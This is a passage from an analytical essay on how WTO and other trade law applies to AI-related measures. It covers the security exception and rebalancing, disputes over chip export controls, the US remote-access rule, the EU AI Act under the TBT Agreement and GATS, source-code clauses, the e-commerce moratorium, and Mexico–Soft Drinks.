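In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed a compromise, which *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) reproduces. It would make the exception self-judging but give the injured state a remedy through a non-violation complaint, which does not depend on a breach. Such a dispute would work as follows:

1. The injured state agrees not to challenge the use of the security exception.
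2. The other state agrees not to contest the non-violation claim, provided the injured state has not already taken countermeasures.
3. An arbitrator calculates the harm.
4. The injured state may suspend tariff concessions up to that amount, and the security measure stays in place.

Trade lawyers call this rebalancing. Its supporters do not expect the measure to disappear, but they want it to have a price.

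Existing law would make such a claim difficult. *Straight to Rebalancing*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before this proposal, identifies three obstacles, including the requirement that the injured state show it could not reasonably have anticipated the measure when it negotiated the concession. The United States lost a non-violation complaint about Japan's market for photographic film. According to CSIS, no country has won one at the WTO, although Chile won one under the GATT in 1950.

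The second obstacle is that the remedy may not include retaliation. For non-violation cases, Article 26 of the DSU calls for a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" and does not mention retaliation. Nicholas Lamp, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, thinks the winner could still get permission to retaliate under the ordinary procedure. Simon Lester, a co-founder of WorldTradeLaw.net, thinks Article 26 is a separate and weaker system.

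Finally, Article 26 applies only if the measure does not conflict with WTO rules. A panel might therefore have to examine whether the measure is legal, which the United States wants to avoid.

The 2024 proposal would avoid these obstacles by agreement. The responding state would concede the claim, and the injured state would gain an express right to retaliate. But the blog post that reproduces the proposal asks how members would make the guidelines binding, and whether the United States was ready for all the arbitrations its own security measures might cause.

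CSIS opposes rebalancing altogether because it thinks the approach would encourage governments to break the rules first and answer for it later, at a time when they call more and more economic measures security measures. But a government that loses a security case today can avoid any consequences by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, and rebalancing would at least impose some.

The offer may no longer stand, because the March 2026 proposal kept the self-judging interpretation but left out the non-violation route. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* asks whether the Trump administration still supports it.

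### Would rebalancing suit AI measures?

Suppose a government fears sabotage and bans a rival's AI models from its hospitals and power stations. The two countries still trade and keep their embassies open. Under the ruling on Hong Kong, a panel would probably find no emergency. The exception's other grounds, nuclear materials and supplying an army, don't cover the ban, so the exception would fail even if the danger were real. Signs of cooperation, such as the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026, could count as evidence against an emergency.

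Newer trade agreements cover this kind of case better. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China, Japan and Australia, has a similar exception that also covers protecting critical public infrastructure, such as communications and power.

Rebalancing would suit the ban on AI models in some ways. The government would not have to reveal secret intelligence about the models or persuade a panel that its fears were justified. If the rival's companies lost $200 million a year in sales, the rival could raise tariffs on $200 million of the banning country's goods. The government would probably accept that cost if it truly feared sabotage, but it might hesitate if it mainly wanted to help its own AI companies.

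However, the amount of retaliation allowed would be hard to set. If a government bans foreign models before they have many customers, the provable loss is small, but the protected companies can take over the market as it grows. Arbitrators could reduce this problem with a formula that raises the limit on retaliation each year as the market grows. A small country would also gain little from a right to raise tariffs, the only form of retaliation in the 2024 proposal.

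The method is less suitable when a government stops its own companies from selling AI abroad, because the injured state has lost access to a technology, whereas arbitrators have usually measured lost exports. American controls on advanced chips raise this problem. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, finds it a close call whether those controls break the GATT and whether the security exception could excuse them.

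Rebalancing would be a poor model for the security clause of a new AI agreement because it lets a state keep the disputed measure. Other states can tolerate that if they have lost only sales. But if a treaty capped the size of training runs because larger ones were dangerous, a party could declare an oversized run essential to its security and continue it, accepting higher tariffs as the consequence. The other parties would still face the danger the cap was meant to prevent.

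## Can controls on AI chips be challenged at the WTO?

A WTO member can challenge another member's export controls just as it can challenge a tariff. Two governments have done so over chips. China's case against the United States has stalled, and South Korea withdrew its case against Japan. According to Jaffe, no panel has decided whether export controls that a government defends on security grounds break the GATT. The closest precedent is a 1949 vote by GATT members.

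### China's complaint against the United States (DS615)

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment. Exporters needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse. The rule also covered many products that foreign factories make with American technology and limited the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers.

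China asked for consultations on 12 December 2022. Its commerce ministry called the case "a necessary way to address our concerns", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs*. China relied on the WTO's agreements on goods, services and intellectual property, and on the Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (TRIMS), which bans investment rules that conflict with certain GATT duties.

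| Provision | What China claims |
|---|---|
| GATT Article I | The United States treats exports to China worse than the same exports to other members |
| GATT Article XI | The controls restrict exports by means other than a tax |
| GATT Article X | The United States told some chip companies to apply for licences before it published the rule, and it administers the controls unfairly |
| GATS Article VI | The United States does not apply its limits on Americans' activities objectively or offer prompt review |
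| TRIPS Article 28 | The controls stop patent owners from transferring or licensing their patents |
| TRIMS Article 2 | The controls are investment measures that break GATT Article XI |

China widened the complaint in February and September 2023, and again in January 2025 after a new round of American controls.

The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but said that national security raises "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO. It repeated this position when Taiwan asked to join the talks. The American ambassador accepted Taiwan's request in a letter to its representative, noting that Taiwan's chip industry earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021 (Pagán, 2023). The United States turned down a similar request from Russia, citing the invasion of Ukraine.

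China became entitled to request a panel in February 2023. Jaffe reports that it had still not done so three years after filing the complaint. China gave no sign of reviving the case when it protested against a new American chip rule in November 2026.

The United States' ability to block an unfavourable ruling by appealing into the void cannot fully explain China's delay. The United States could also block a ruling in the dispute over its clean-energy tax credits, yet China had a panel about six months after it complained, according to USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act*. A chip case carries an additional risk for China, because a panel might accept the security defence and give the American controls a legal endorsement.

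So far China has gained mainly publicity from the case. The state-run China Daily article *China's chip suit at WTO aims to safeguard supply chains* (Ma and Li, 2022) presented the complaint as proof that China upholds multilateralism.

### South Korea's complaint against Japan (DS590)

In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three materials used in making chips. Japanese exporters could no longer use bulk licences for these sales, though they still could for sales to other countries. In September 2019 South Korea brought a WTO complaint under GATT Articles I and XI, among other provisions. Japan never answered the complaint in writing at the WTO, but its trade minister told a press conference in June 2020 that the controls were consistent with WTO rules and did not disrupt supply chains.

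South Korea withdrew the case in March 2023, before any panel had ruled. The two governments were repairing their relations, and Japan lifted the special controls on the three materials the same month. South Korea got the result it wanted, but it is hard to tell how much the complaint contributed.

By then, according to research that Jaffe cites, the controls had drastically cut trade in the affected materials between Japan and South Korea, and both countries were trading more with the United States. South Korea also exported more chip-making equipment to China, which suggests that some Korean companies moved production there.

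### Do the controls discriminate between countries?

If China asked for a panel, the panel would probably decide first whether the controls broke a GATT rule and then consider the security exception. Panels have followed that order since the Saudi case, despite American objections.

Article I requires most-favoured-nation treatment for exports as well as imports. It applies to "all rules and formalities" connected with exporting and protects products "destined for" any member. China says that under the American rules, companies that apply to export can expect approval for some other countries but usually refusal for China. China would not have to identify a lost sale, because Article I protects the conditions of competition.

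Jaffe accepts that this looks like a breach but doubts that a panel would find one. Governments have coordinated export controls for almost as long as the GATT has existed, first through COCOM, a Western committee, and since 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Hardly anyone has claimed that these controls violate Article I.

Czechoslovakia challenged American export controls under the GATT in 1949, in the fourth dispute in the agreement's history. After the Second World War, the United States required licences for exports to some European destinations, particularly in Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia argued that Article I required the same formalities for every country. The American delegate replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for security restrictions. Cuba's delegate thought there was no need to decide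 what the article required, because the security exception overrode it.

The Canadian chairman agreed with that approach. Czechoslovakia wanted the parties to decide whether the American regulations conformed to Article I, but the chairman asked them only whether the United States had justified its actions under the GATT's exceptions. The parties rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia in favor.

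The vote only weakly supports Jaffe's doubts about Article I, because the chairman had kept that question out of the decision. Cuba's argument even suggests that the United States needed the exception. The decision was also political. Governments made it early in the Cold War and gave no legal reasoning. Russia cited the decision in the transit case 70 years later, but the panel still reviewed Russia's security defence.

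### Is an export licence a forbidden restriction?

Article XI bans restrictions on exports other than taxes and similar charges. The best-known modern case about it is China–Rare Earths, which the United States, the EU and Japan brought over Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum, metals used in products such as magnets and electronics. China defended its export quotas as conservation measures. It lost in 2014 because the quotas broke Article XI and the conservation exception did not excuse them, and it abolished them the following year. China did not invoke the security exception, although the metals are also used in weapons.

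Jaffe also notes that the complainants did not rely on Article I, and takes this as a sign that governments do not consider it suitable for attacking export controls. But China's quotas limited exports to all countries, so the complainants had no discrimination between destinations to challenge.

The complainants also objected to Chinese rules on which companies could export, such as a minimum capital requirement. They based this objection on promises China made when it joined the WTO, not on Article XI. Jaffe sees this as some evidence that Article XI covers only licences that divide up a quota. A simpler explanation is that the complainants could rely on a specific Chinese promise and did not need a second argument. Article XI also lists quotas and export licences separately, which would be odd if it covered licences only as part of a quota.

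Earlier rulings support China more directly. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had violated Article XI by taking up to three months to issue some export licences for chips going to countries other than the United States. A 1999 panel on Indian import licences held that any licence a government has discretion to refuse is a restriction. If a three-month wait for a chip export licence violates Article XI, a licence that officials normally refuse very probably does too.

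In a later case on Chinese raw materials, a WTO panel said that a government may use licences to carry out a restriction that another WTO provision permits, as long as the licences add no restriction of their own. Jaffe thinks the United States could use this reasoning to avoid a finding of breach if a panel hearing a challenge to its chip controls expected its security defence to succeed.

That would still make the result depend on the security exception. WTO members took a similar approach in 2012, when they agreed to report all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one. The WTO's guide lists the security exception among the possible justifications. Jaffe calls the authorities on Article XI "dizzyingly contradictory", but most of the contradiction disappears if we don't treat the complainants' silence in China–Rare Earths as evidence. China's claim under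 Article XI therefore looks stronger than Jaffe suggests.

A government could avoid Article XI by taxing exports heavily instead of requiring licences. China promised to give up most export taxes when it joined the WTO, but few other members have accepted such limits. The United States could not easily use this option, because its constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Supplying an army or responding to an emergency?

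The United States could base its security defence on an emergency in international relations or on the supply of a military establishment.

An emergency would be hard to prove after the rulings on steel and Hong Kong labels. General concerns about military supplies did not satisfy the steel panel. Washington also issued its latest chip rule shortly before a planned summit between the American and Chinese presidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*).

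The military ground does not require a crisis, and it covers both arms and trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". No panel has applied this clause. The legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, whose work Jaffe discusses, proposes that a panel ask how likely the goods are to reach an army, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether the country restricting them faces military tension.

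Jaffe thinks the American controls could pass such a test. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, so even chips made for commercial use might qualify. American officials have also said the controls are meant to slow China's military modernization and its weapons programmes.

The wording leaves room for dispute, however. Suppose a Chinese internet company buys 10,000 chips and 100 of them end up with the army. China could argue that the company bought the other 9,900 for advertising or search, and that their sale did not have the "purpose" of supplying an army. Czechoslovakia raised this problem in 1949, warning that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential" and that the exception would then cover most peacetime industry.

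The United States could reply that the clause includes indirect supply and that officials cannot tell at the border which chips will reach the army. A company can also use the same chips to train a shopping assistant one month and a military model the next. If a panel accepted that the clause covered this trade, the United States would have wide freedom to decide whether it needed to license all of it.

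China's complaint also quotes an American law that lists leadership in science, technology and manufacturing as an aim of export controls. This helps China argue that the controls protect an economic lead rather than security. But the two aims overlap in AI, because a lead in training models can be both commercial and military.

Jaffe rates the American defence as somewhere between likely to succeed and a close call. The defence seems strongest for the most advanced chips and weaker for civilian items with little military value, which China says the controls also cover.

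### The American rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can still rent them in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict such rentals. The rule took effect three days later, with public comments open until January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. Officials will consider each application individually. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

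Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined computing power. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Under this part of the rule, a Japanese data centre could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence, but would need one to rent out 1,000. Two centres that share work over a network count as one. A centre that already sells more than the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence.

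The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the United States thinks the risk of diversion is high there. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports.

The rule formally controls goods, but its first requirement depends on who buys a service, which raises a question under the GATS. China's existing GATS claim in DS615 concerns the limits on Americans' activities, so a challenge to the new rule would need further claims. The GATS mainly protects service suppliers. A Chinese company that loses access to a Malaysian data centre is a customer, and the supplier that loses business is Malaysian.

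Malaysia might therefore have the better claim. It could argue that the United States treats Malaysian data centres worse than Japanese ones, since the Japanese ones need licences only if they serve the restricted customers on a large scale. But WTO services cases have normally concerned access to the respondent's own market, and here a Malaysian company is selling to a Chinese one. The GATS, read literally, covers that sale, because it defines trade in services to include supply from one member's territory into that of any other member. A panel might still hesitate to apply the definition to American rules about trade between two other countries.

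A claim about the chips themselves would be simpler. Malaysia could argue under Articles I and XI of the GATT that the United States requires a licence for chip exports to Malaysia but often not for exports of the same chips to Japan. The United States would then have to show that trade with Malaysia indirectly supplies China's army. The Bureau of Industry and Security says rented computing power can be used to train models that help develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage.

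The exemption for recommender systems supports that defence, because they have little military value. The exemption for American companies is harder to defend. The United States could say that it can supervise its own companies more easily, but Malaysia could answer that the rule gives American cloud providers an advantage over Malaysian competitors.

A country that depends on American chips may not want to bring such a case. The Commerce Department says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

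China responded the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither report mentions a WTO complaint.

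### China's own export controls

In December 2024, China responded to new American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have both industrial and military uses. Jaffe describes the ban as retaliation.

A ban on exports is the clearest kind of restriction under Article XI, and a ban on exports to only one country also raises a problem under Article I. If China defended its ban as a response to American violations, it would have to explain why it had not first obtained a ruling, as Article 23 of the DSU requires. China would probably do better to argue that the metals could supply the American military.

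To defend its own controls on metals, China would then need a broad reading of the clause that it wants a panel to read narrowly in DS615. A ruling that ordinary commercial chips fall outside the clause could weaken that defence, which may be another reason China is reluctant to ask for a panel. As a third party in the Russian transit case, China supported review of the security exception but urged the panel to use "extreme caution".

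China has also gained a concession through its mineral controls that it has not gained through DS615. The Entity List is a US list of foreign organizations that need special permission to receive American technology. In September 2025 the United States extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. About a month later it agreed to suspend the extension for a year, and China agreed to reduce its controls on critical minerals in return. The deal did not remove the chip controls that China had challenged at the WTO.

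## Which other AI disputes does existing trade law reach?

As well as export controls, WTO members can challenge product rules for AI, limits on AI services, subsidies, and bans on foreign models, all of which restrict or distort trade. WTO law does not require governments to make AI safe, so a country breaks no trade rule by letting companies release dangerous models without testing them.

Other countries cannot treat lax regulation as an unfair subsidy either. Suppose one country requires safety tests that add $50 million to the cost of a model, and another requires none. The untested model may be cheaper, but the WTO's subsidies agreement covers support that a government gives to companies, and a decision not to regulate doesn't count as support. The stricter country can require the same tests for imported models, but it may then have to defend the tests before a WTO panel.

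TRIPS is different because a government can break it by doing too little, as a panel found in the Saudi piracy case. A government that ignored AI developers' unlawful copying of foreign works might face a similar claim, but the claim would protect copyright owners rather than people whom unsafe AI might harm.

### Product rules and the EU AI Act

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) covers mandatory rules about a product's characteristics and the tests that show whether a product meets them. These rules may not treat imports worse than similar domestic products or restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security. Governments must base them on international standards unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving the rules' objectives.

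The meat-label dispute, US–COOL, arose under this agreement. An AI law might violate it, as the labeling rules did, if developers had to compile thousands of pages of training records, regulators used only a few of those pages, and most of the burden fell on foreign companies.

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the obvious candidate for a challenge. Sekine (2024) describes it as a comprehensive law that regulates AI across sectors according to risk. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must show that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them in the EU. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it.

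*Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the Act's bans could conflict with both agreements. A ban restricts trade completely, so a complainant could argue that warnings or human review would be enough. The EU could reply that it wants to prevent these uses altogether and that milder rules would not do so. That is a good answer if the EU applies the bans equally to its own companies, because WTO members may choose how much protection they want.

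The EU's technical standards may be easier to challenge. A developer that follows the official European standards can presume that its system complies with the parts of the Act they cover. If suitable standards aren't ready, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself. ITIF (2023), an American technology think tank, complained that the EU's plans ignored years of work on AI by a joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. It added that common specifications lack the transparency and appeals process of international standards. The EU would have to explain why the international standards did not suit its aims. It might argue, for example, that a standard for managing risk within a company does too little to protect job applicants from discrimination.

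AI also fits awkwardly into the TBT Agreement, which covers products. Ko (고, 2026), an official at South Korea's trade ministry, points out that the agreement's drafters had in mind tangible goods that do not change, whereas AI can be both a good and a service and keeps changing. A developer may update a model several times in the months after it passes a safety test. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A foreign developer's government could claim that repeated tests are stricter than necessary, and a panel would need to decide how much an update can change a model before the old test stops being reliable.

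Software in a car or a medical device clearly falls under the agreement, but a chatbot in a foreign data centre may not. South Korea once answered a complaint about its standard for wireless internet software by saying that the matter belonged under the GATS. According to Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (2025), governments have not raised this kind of objection recently, even over the AI Act.

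WTO members have obtained answers from the EU about the AI Act without suing. In the TBT Committee, members can raise "specific trade concerns" about one another's rules, usually while they are still drafts. China raised eight points about the draft AI Act, including a request to narrow the definition of an AI system. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's. China later dropped the request, and the definition in the final Act is still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU clarified its law for others but did not take their input.

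China has also objected to other EU technology rules, raising 14 of the 16 concerns about digital products that the EU had faced in the committee by mid-2025. One of them, listed in the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023), was about cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements.

These discussions may prevent some disputes, though nobody can count how many. By late 2025 members had raised 886 concerns of all kinds in the committee, while only 57 disputes had involved the TBT Agreement and 11 had led to findings under it. On digital products, the two sides often just repeat themselves. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Encryption Law 27 times and its Cybersecurity Law 26 times. Smaller developing countries have hardly taken part in the digital discussions. The WTO secretariat warned in *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) that differing national AI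 rules could limit trade opportunities, particularly for small companies.

### AI supplied as a service

The GATS probably applies when a company in one country pays to use a model that runs in another. Most-favoured-nation treatment covers nearly all services, so a government that admits one country's AI services generally has to admit similar services from other members on the same terms. The market access and national treatment obligations apply only to the sectors a member has listed in its schedule.

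Under the market access rule, a government may not limit the number of suppliers or the volume of a service in a listed sector unless it reserved the right to do so. In Antigua's gambling case, the Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote betting as a quota of zero. A government that had fully opened a sector and then banned all remote AI services in it would also be setting a quota of zero.

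Finding the right sector is difficult because most schedules date from the 1990s and do not mention AI. A model that drafts contracts could count as data processing, which the United States and the EU both listed with few limits, or as a legal service, on which members kept many more restrictions. The gambling case shows that a government may have opened a sector without meaning to. Panels have applied the principle of technological neutrality, under which a commitment generally covers new ways of delivering the same service.

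According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), many developing countries made relatively few commitments on services supplied from abroad. They therefore have more freedom to restrict foreign AI services than the United States or the EU does.

### Subsidies and local-content rules

If a province halved the price of electricity for data centres that use domestic AI chips, the discount would be a prohibited subsidy, like the American clean-energy bonus. The complainant would not have to prove that its chip makers had lost sales.

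If the province offered cheap electricity to all data centres, whatever chips they used, a complaint would be much harder. The complainant would have to show harm to its own producers of goods, but data centres sell services. The subsidies agreement covers only goods, and the GATS does little more than commit members to negotiate rules on subsidies for services.

The United States brought an early case about chips against China in March 2004. China was refunding part of its value-added tax on chips made in China, so imported chips were taxed more. China agreed that July to end the refunds.

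The usual defences are hard to apply to such measures, because a preference for domestic chips does little to protect health or morals. A government could cite security. It could also buy the chips for its own use, since WTO members may favour domestic suppliers in government purchases unless they have joined a separate procurement agreement.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, suggested in a paper for the 2026 ministerial conference that WTO members use the WTO's committees to expose the effects of industrial subsidies where formal disputes are politically unrealistic. Many large economies support their own chip makers, so a government that files a dispute over another's subsidies may expect a complaint about its own.

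### Bans on foreign models and apps

A ban on foreign robots would be a quantitative restriction under the GATT. But most foreign AI models reach their users online, so a ban on them would usually raise the GATS questions about schedules and discrimination. If a government banned a Chinese model but allowed a similar American one, China could claim most-favoured-nation treatment even if the government had never listed that sector in its schedule.

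In October 2020 China told the WTO's services council that planned American bans on TikTok and WeChat broke WTO rules. The United States replied that it was protecting national security. China has also complained in several WTO bodies about restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese suppliers of 5G equipment. In May 2026 it objected to a draft EU cybersecurity law that would let the EU designate countries as cybersecurity risks, as Feng (2026) reported in *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*.

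The government imposing such a ban would probably invoke the security exception. But the TBT Agreement lists national security among its legitimate objectives, so a panel has reason to ask whether a product rule is stricter than security requires. The United States relied on this when India argued that its telecoms rules fell outside the agreement because they concerned security. It is unsettled whether a government that lost on this point could still rely on the GATT's security exception.

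A government can more easily ban a foreign model from its own offices, because the main WTO rules against discrimination do not cover what governments buy for their own use.

### The general exceptions

Article XX of the GATT and Article XIV of the GATS excuse measures that would otherwise break the rules. The aims they list include protecting public morals, protecting human life or health, and securing compliance with other laws that are consistent with WTO rules. Under the GATS, those laws may concern fraud, privacy or safety. The TBT Agreement has no such list, because the reason for a measure is already considered in deciding whether it breaches the agreement.

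A government that relies on these exceptions has to pass three tests:

1. The measure must serve one of the listed aims.
2. It must be necessary. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much trade the measure restricts. The complainant can propose a milder measure that would work as well.
3. The government must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates unjustifiably between countries or disguises a trade barrier.

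The American gambling laws failed only the third test, while the clean-energy bonus failed the first.

AI laws could serve several of these aims. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after the companies behind it failed to explain adequately how they handled personal data. If China challenged the block at the WTO, the EU could cite the need to enforce its privacy law. A government that stopped a model from helping people make pathogens could cite the protection of health.

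A health defence could succeed even though experts disagree about how dangerous such models are. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a French ban on asbestos and ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority scientific opinion. It did not require France to quantify the risk. A government would still need some evidence about the model it restricted, and a general fear of AI would probably not be enough.

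### Source-code clauses outside the WTO

Some trade agreements limit what a safety regulator can demand to see of how an AI model works. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, bans governments from requiring access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of selling or using it. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure.

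The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) also protects algorithms expressed in source code. However, it lets a regulator obtain the code or the algorithm for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. For example, a regulator investigating a chatbot that gives users dangerous medical advice could demand its code. A rule requiring every developer to submit its code before release would be harder to defend, because a developer could argue that a standing requirement is not a specific examination. The regulator could answer that it examines one specific model at a time. Both agreements also have general exceptions like those in the GATS.

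These clauses probably allow most safety tests. A regulator that prompts a model and studies its outputs does not need its source code. The model's weights are not instructions that a programmer wrote, so they do not fit the ordinary meaning of source code. But the agreements do not mention weights, and a developer could argue that the weights contain the algorithm.

Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, want future agreements to state that source-code clauses do not stop governments from requiring information about the security and resilience of AI infrastructure. They also want agreements to require access to audit logs for high-risk systems and notice of AI safety incidents. Little of this exists yet. They cite a WTO figure that only 2 per cent of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit provision on AI by October 2025, and most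 of those provisions are promises to try to cooperate.

A group of WTO members discussed source code in its own negotiations on electronic commerce, but left it out of the final agreement after the United States withdrew support for rules on source code and data flows. The Agreement on Electronic Commerce has 67 participants, not including the United States. Other members have blocked its addition to WTO rules, so the participants are using interim arrangements. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports Pakistan's objection that the participants want to use the WTO's secretariat, including in disputes, without the consent of all WTO members.

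### The lapsed ban on duties on electronic transmissions

In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They usually renewed this e-commerce moratorium every two years. It lapsed after the failed ministerial conferences of 1999 and 2003, and members restored it both times.

The moratorium lapsed again in March 2026. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) describes its renewal as almost the only substantive decision before ministers in Yaoundé. The United States wanted to extend the moratorium to the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Türkiye for blocking a text that 164 members had accepted. Jose's account is more even-handed and notes that the United States had first sought a permanent ban. Türkiye dropped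 its opposition to a temporary extension in May, but the WTO's General Council made no decision on the moratorium at its October meeting either, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Members never agreed on what the moratorium covered. Some developing countries thought it covered only the signal, so a government could still charge duty on the film or program the signal carried. Others thought it covered digital versions of goods, such as films and software, but not services. The United States, the EU and others read it as covering everything that travels electronically, which would include a chatbot's answers. If the broadest reading was right, the end of the moratorium removed a barrier to charging, for example, a 10 per cent duty on a $20 subscription to a foreign model.

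Such a duty could still break the GATS if the country had listed the service and domestic providers did not have to pay. It would also be hard to collect, because customs officers would have to decide when the import took place, what it was worth and which country it came from. Jose therefore does not expect countries to introduce duties quickly. A consumption tax on both domestic and foreign subscriptions would be easier to run and would not discriminate.

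A government could not have sued over a breach of the moratorium even while it was in force. Ministers had adopted it as a declaration outside the agreements that the DSU covers, so it gave no right to retaliate.

Some members have since made narrower promises. On 7 May 2026 the United States and 18 others pledged not to charge these duties among themselves, The Nation Thailand reported. By September the pledge had 25 sponsors, counting the EU as one. Under the pledge, a transmission "includes the content", according to Kanth (2026) in *WTO*. The United States has also obtained permanent promises in some bilateral tariff deals. Jose warns that countries making these newer promises may give up the exceptions that a full trade agreement normally contains.

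### A licence for foreign models, argued both ways

Suppose country A requires a licence for every large general-purpose model. To get one, a developer must give a government laboratory a copy of the model's weights for 60 days. Two domestic developers comply. A developer in country B, which offers its model only online, refuses because it fears that someone will steal the weights. A denies it a licence, and B sues under the GATS. A's GATS schedule lists data processing without limits.

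B would first argue that the refusal amounts to a quota of zero. A would reply that it has not limited the number of suppliers, since any developer that passes the test can enter the market. A's argument is probably stronger, because a standard that a supplier can meet differs from a complete ban.

On national treatment, B would argue that the same rule is harder on foreigners, because B's developer must send its most valuable asset abroad while domestic developers keep their weights under courts they know. A would point out that the GATS does not require it to compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages that come from being foreign. B would have a stronger case if it could show that A had designed the rule around what its own companies already did.

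If the panel found a breach, A would invoke the health exception and argue that the model might help someone make a pathogen. B would propose milder measures, such as supervised tests on the developer's own servers or accepting test results from B's safety institute. A could answer that its laboratory needs the weights because it retrains models to see whether their safeguards can be removed. That answer would be much weaker if B's developer let the laboratory retrain the model on the developer's servers.

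The result could then depend on whether A had treated domestic models the same way. If the laboratory had tested a domestic model on its developer's servers, or licensed one that gave the same dangerous help, A would probably lose, as the United States did over bets on horse races. If A had applied the rule equally and could show that its tests found dangers that remote tests missed, it would have a strong defence.

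If B won, A would still not have to admit the model without testing it. A could comply with the ruling by testing every developer's model on the developer's own servers, and B's model might still fail.

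## Could trade retaliation lawfully punish a breach of a separate AI agreement?

Suppose 20 WTO members agree to cap the size of AI training runs, and one of them exceeds the cap. If the other 19 raised tariffs on its cars above the ceilings they had promised, they would probably break WTO law, which has no general exception for enforcing other treaties. Mexico once lost a case in which it tried to use an existing exception for that purpose.

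### Mexico–Soft Drinks

The dispute began over whether the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) entitled Mexico to sell its surplus sugar in the United States from 2000. The United States relied on side letters that limited those sales, but Mexico said the responsible ministers had never signed them. As Davey and Sapir (2009) recount in *The Soft Drinks Case*, Mexico tried to take the matter to a NAFTA panel in 2000. The NAFTA governments had never agreed on a list of panellists, so Mexico needed American help to form the panel, and the United States did not cooperate.

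In January 2002 Mexico put a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax ended almost all American exports of corn syrup to Mexico. The United States complained to the WTO that the tax broke the national treatment rule. Mexico did not answer that claim, but argued that Article XX(d) of the GATT excused the tax. This exception covers measures "necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are themselves consistent with the GATT. Mexico said NAFTA was such a law, and the tax was a way to make the United States obey it.

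The WTO Appellate Body rejected this defence in March 2006. It read "laws or regulations" as the domestic rules of the country that invokes the exception. The examples in Article XX(d), such as customs enforcement and patent protection, are matters governments usually regulate through domestic law. Another paragraph of the same article mentions obligations under commodity agreements between governments, which suggests the drafters named treaties when they meant them.

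The Appellate Body also worried that if Mexico could use Article XX(d) to enforce NAFTA, governments could use it to enforce the WTO agreements too, and so avoid the DSU's rules on authorized retaliation. Mexico's reading would also require a panel to assume or decide that the United States had broken NAFTA, and the judges saw no basis in the DSU for panels to "adjudicate non-WTO disputes".

Mexico kept the unlawful tax for five years and removed it in January 2007, after the two governments had settled their dispute over sweeteners.

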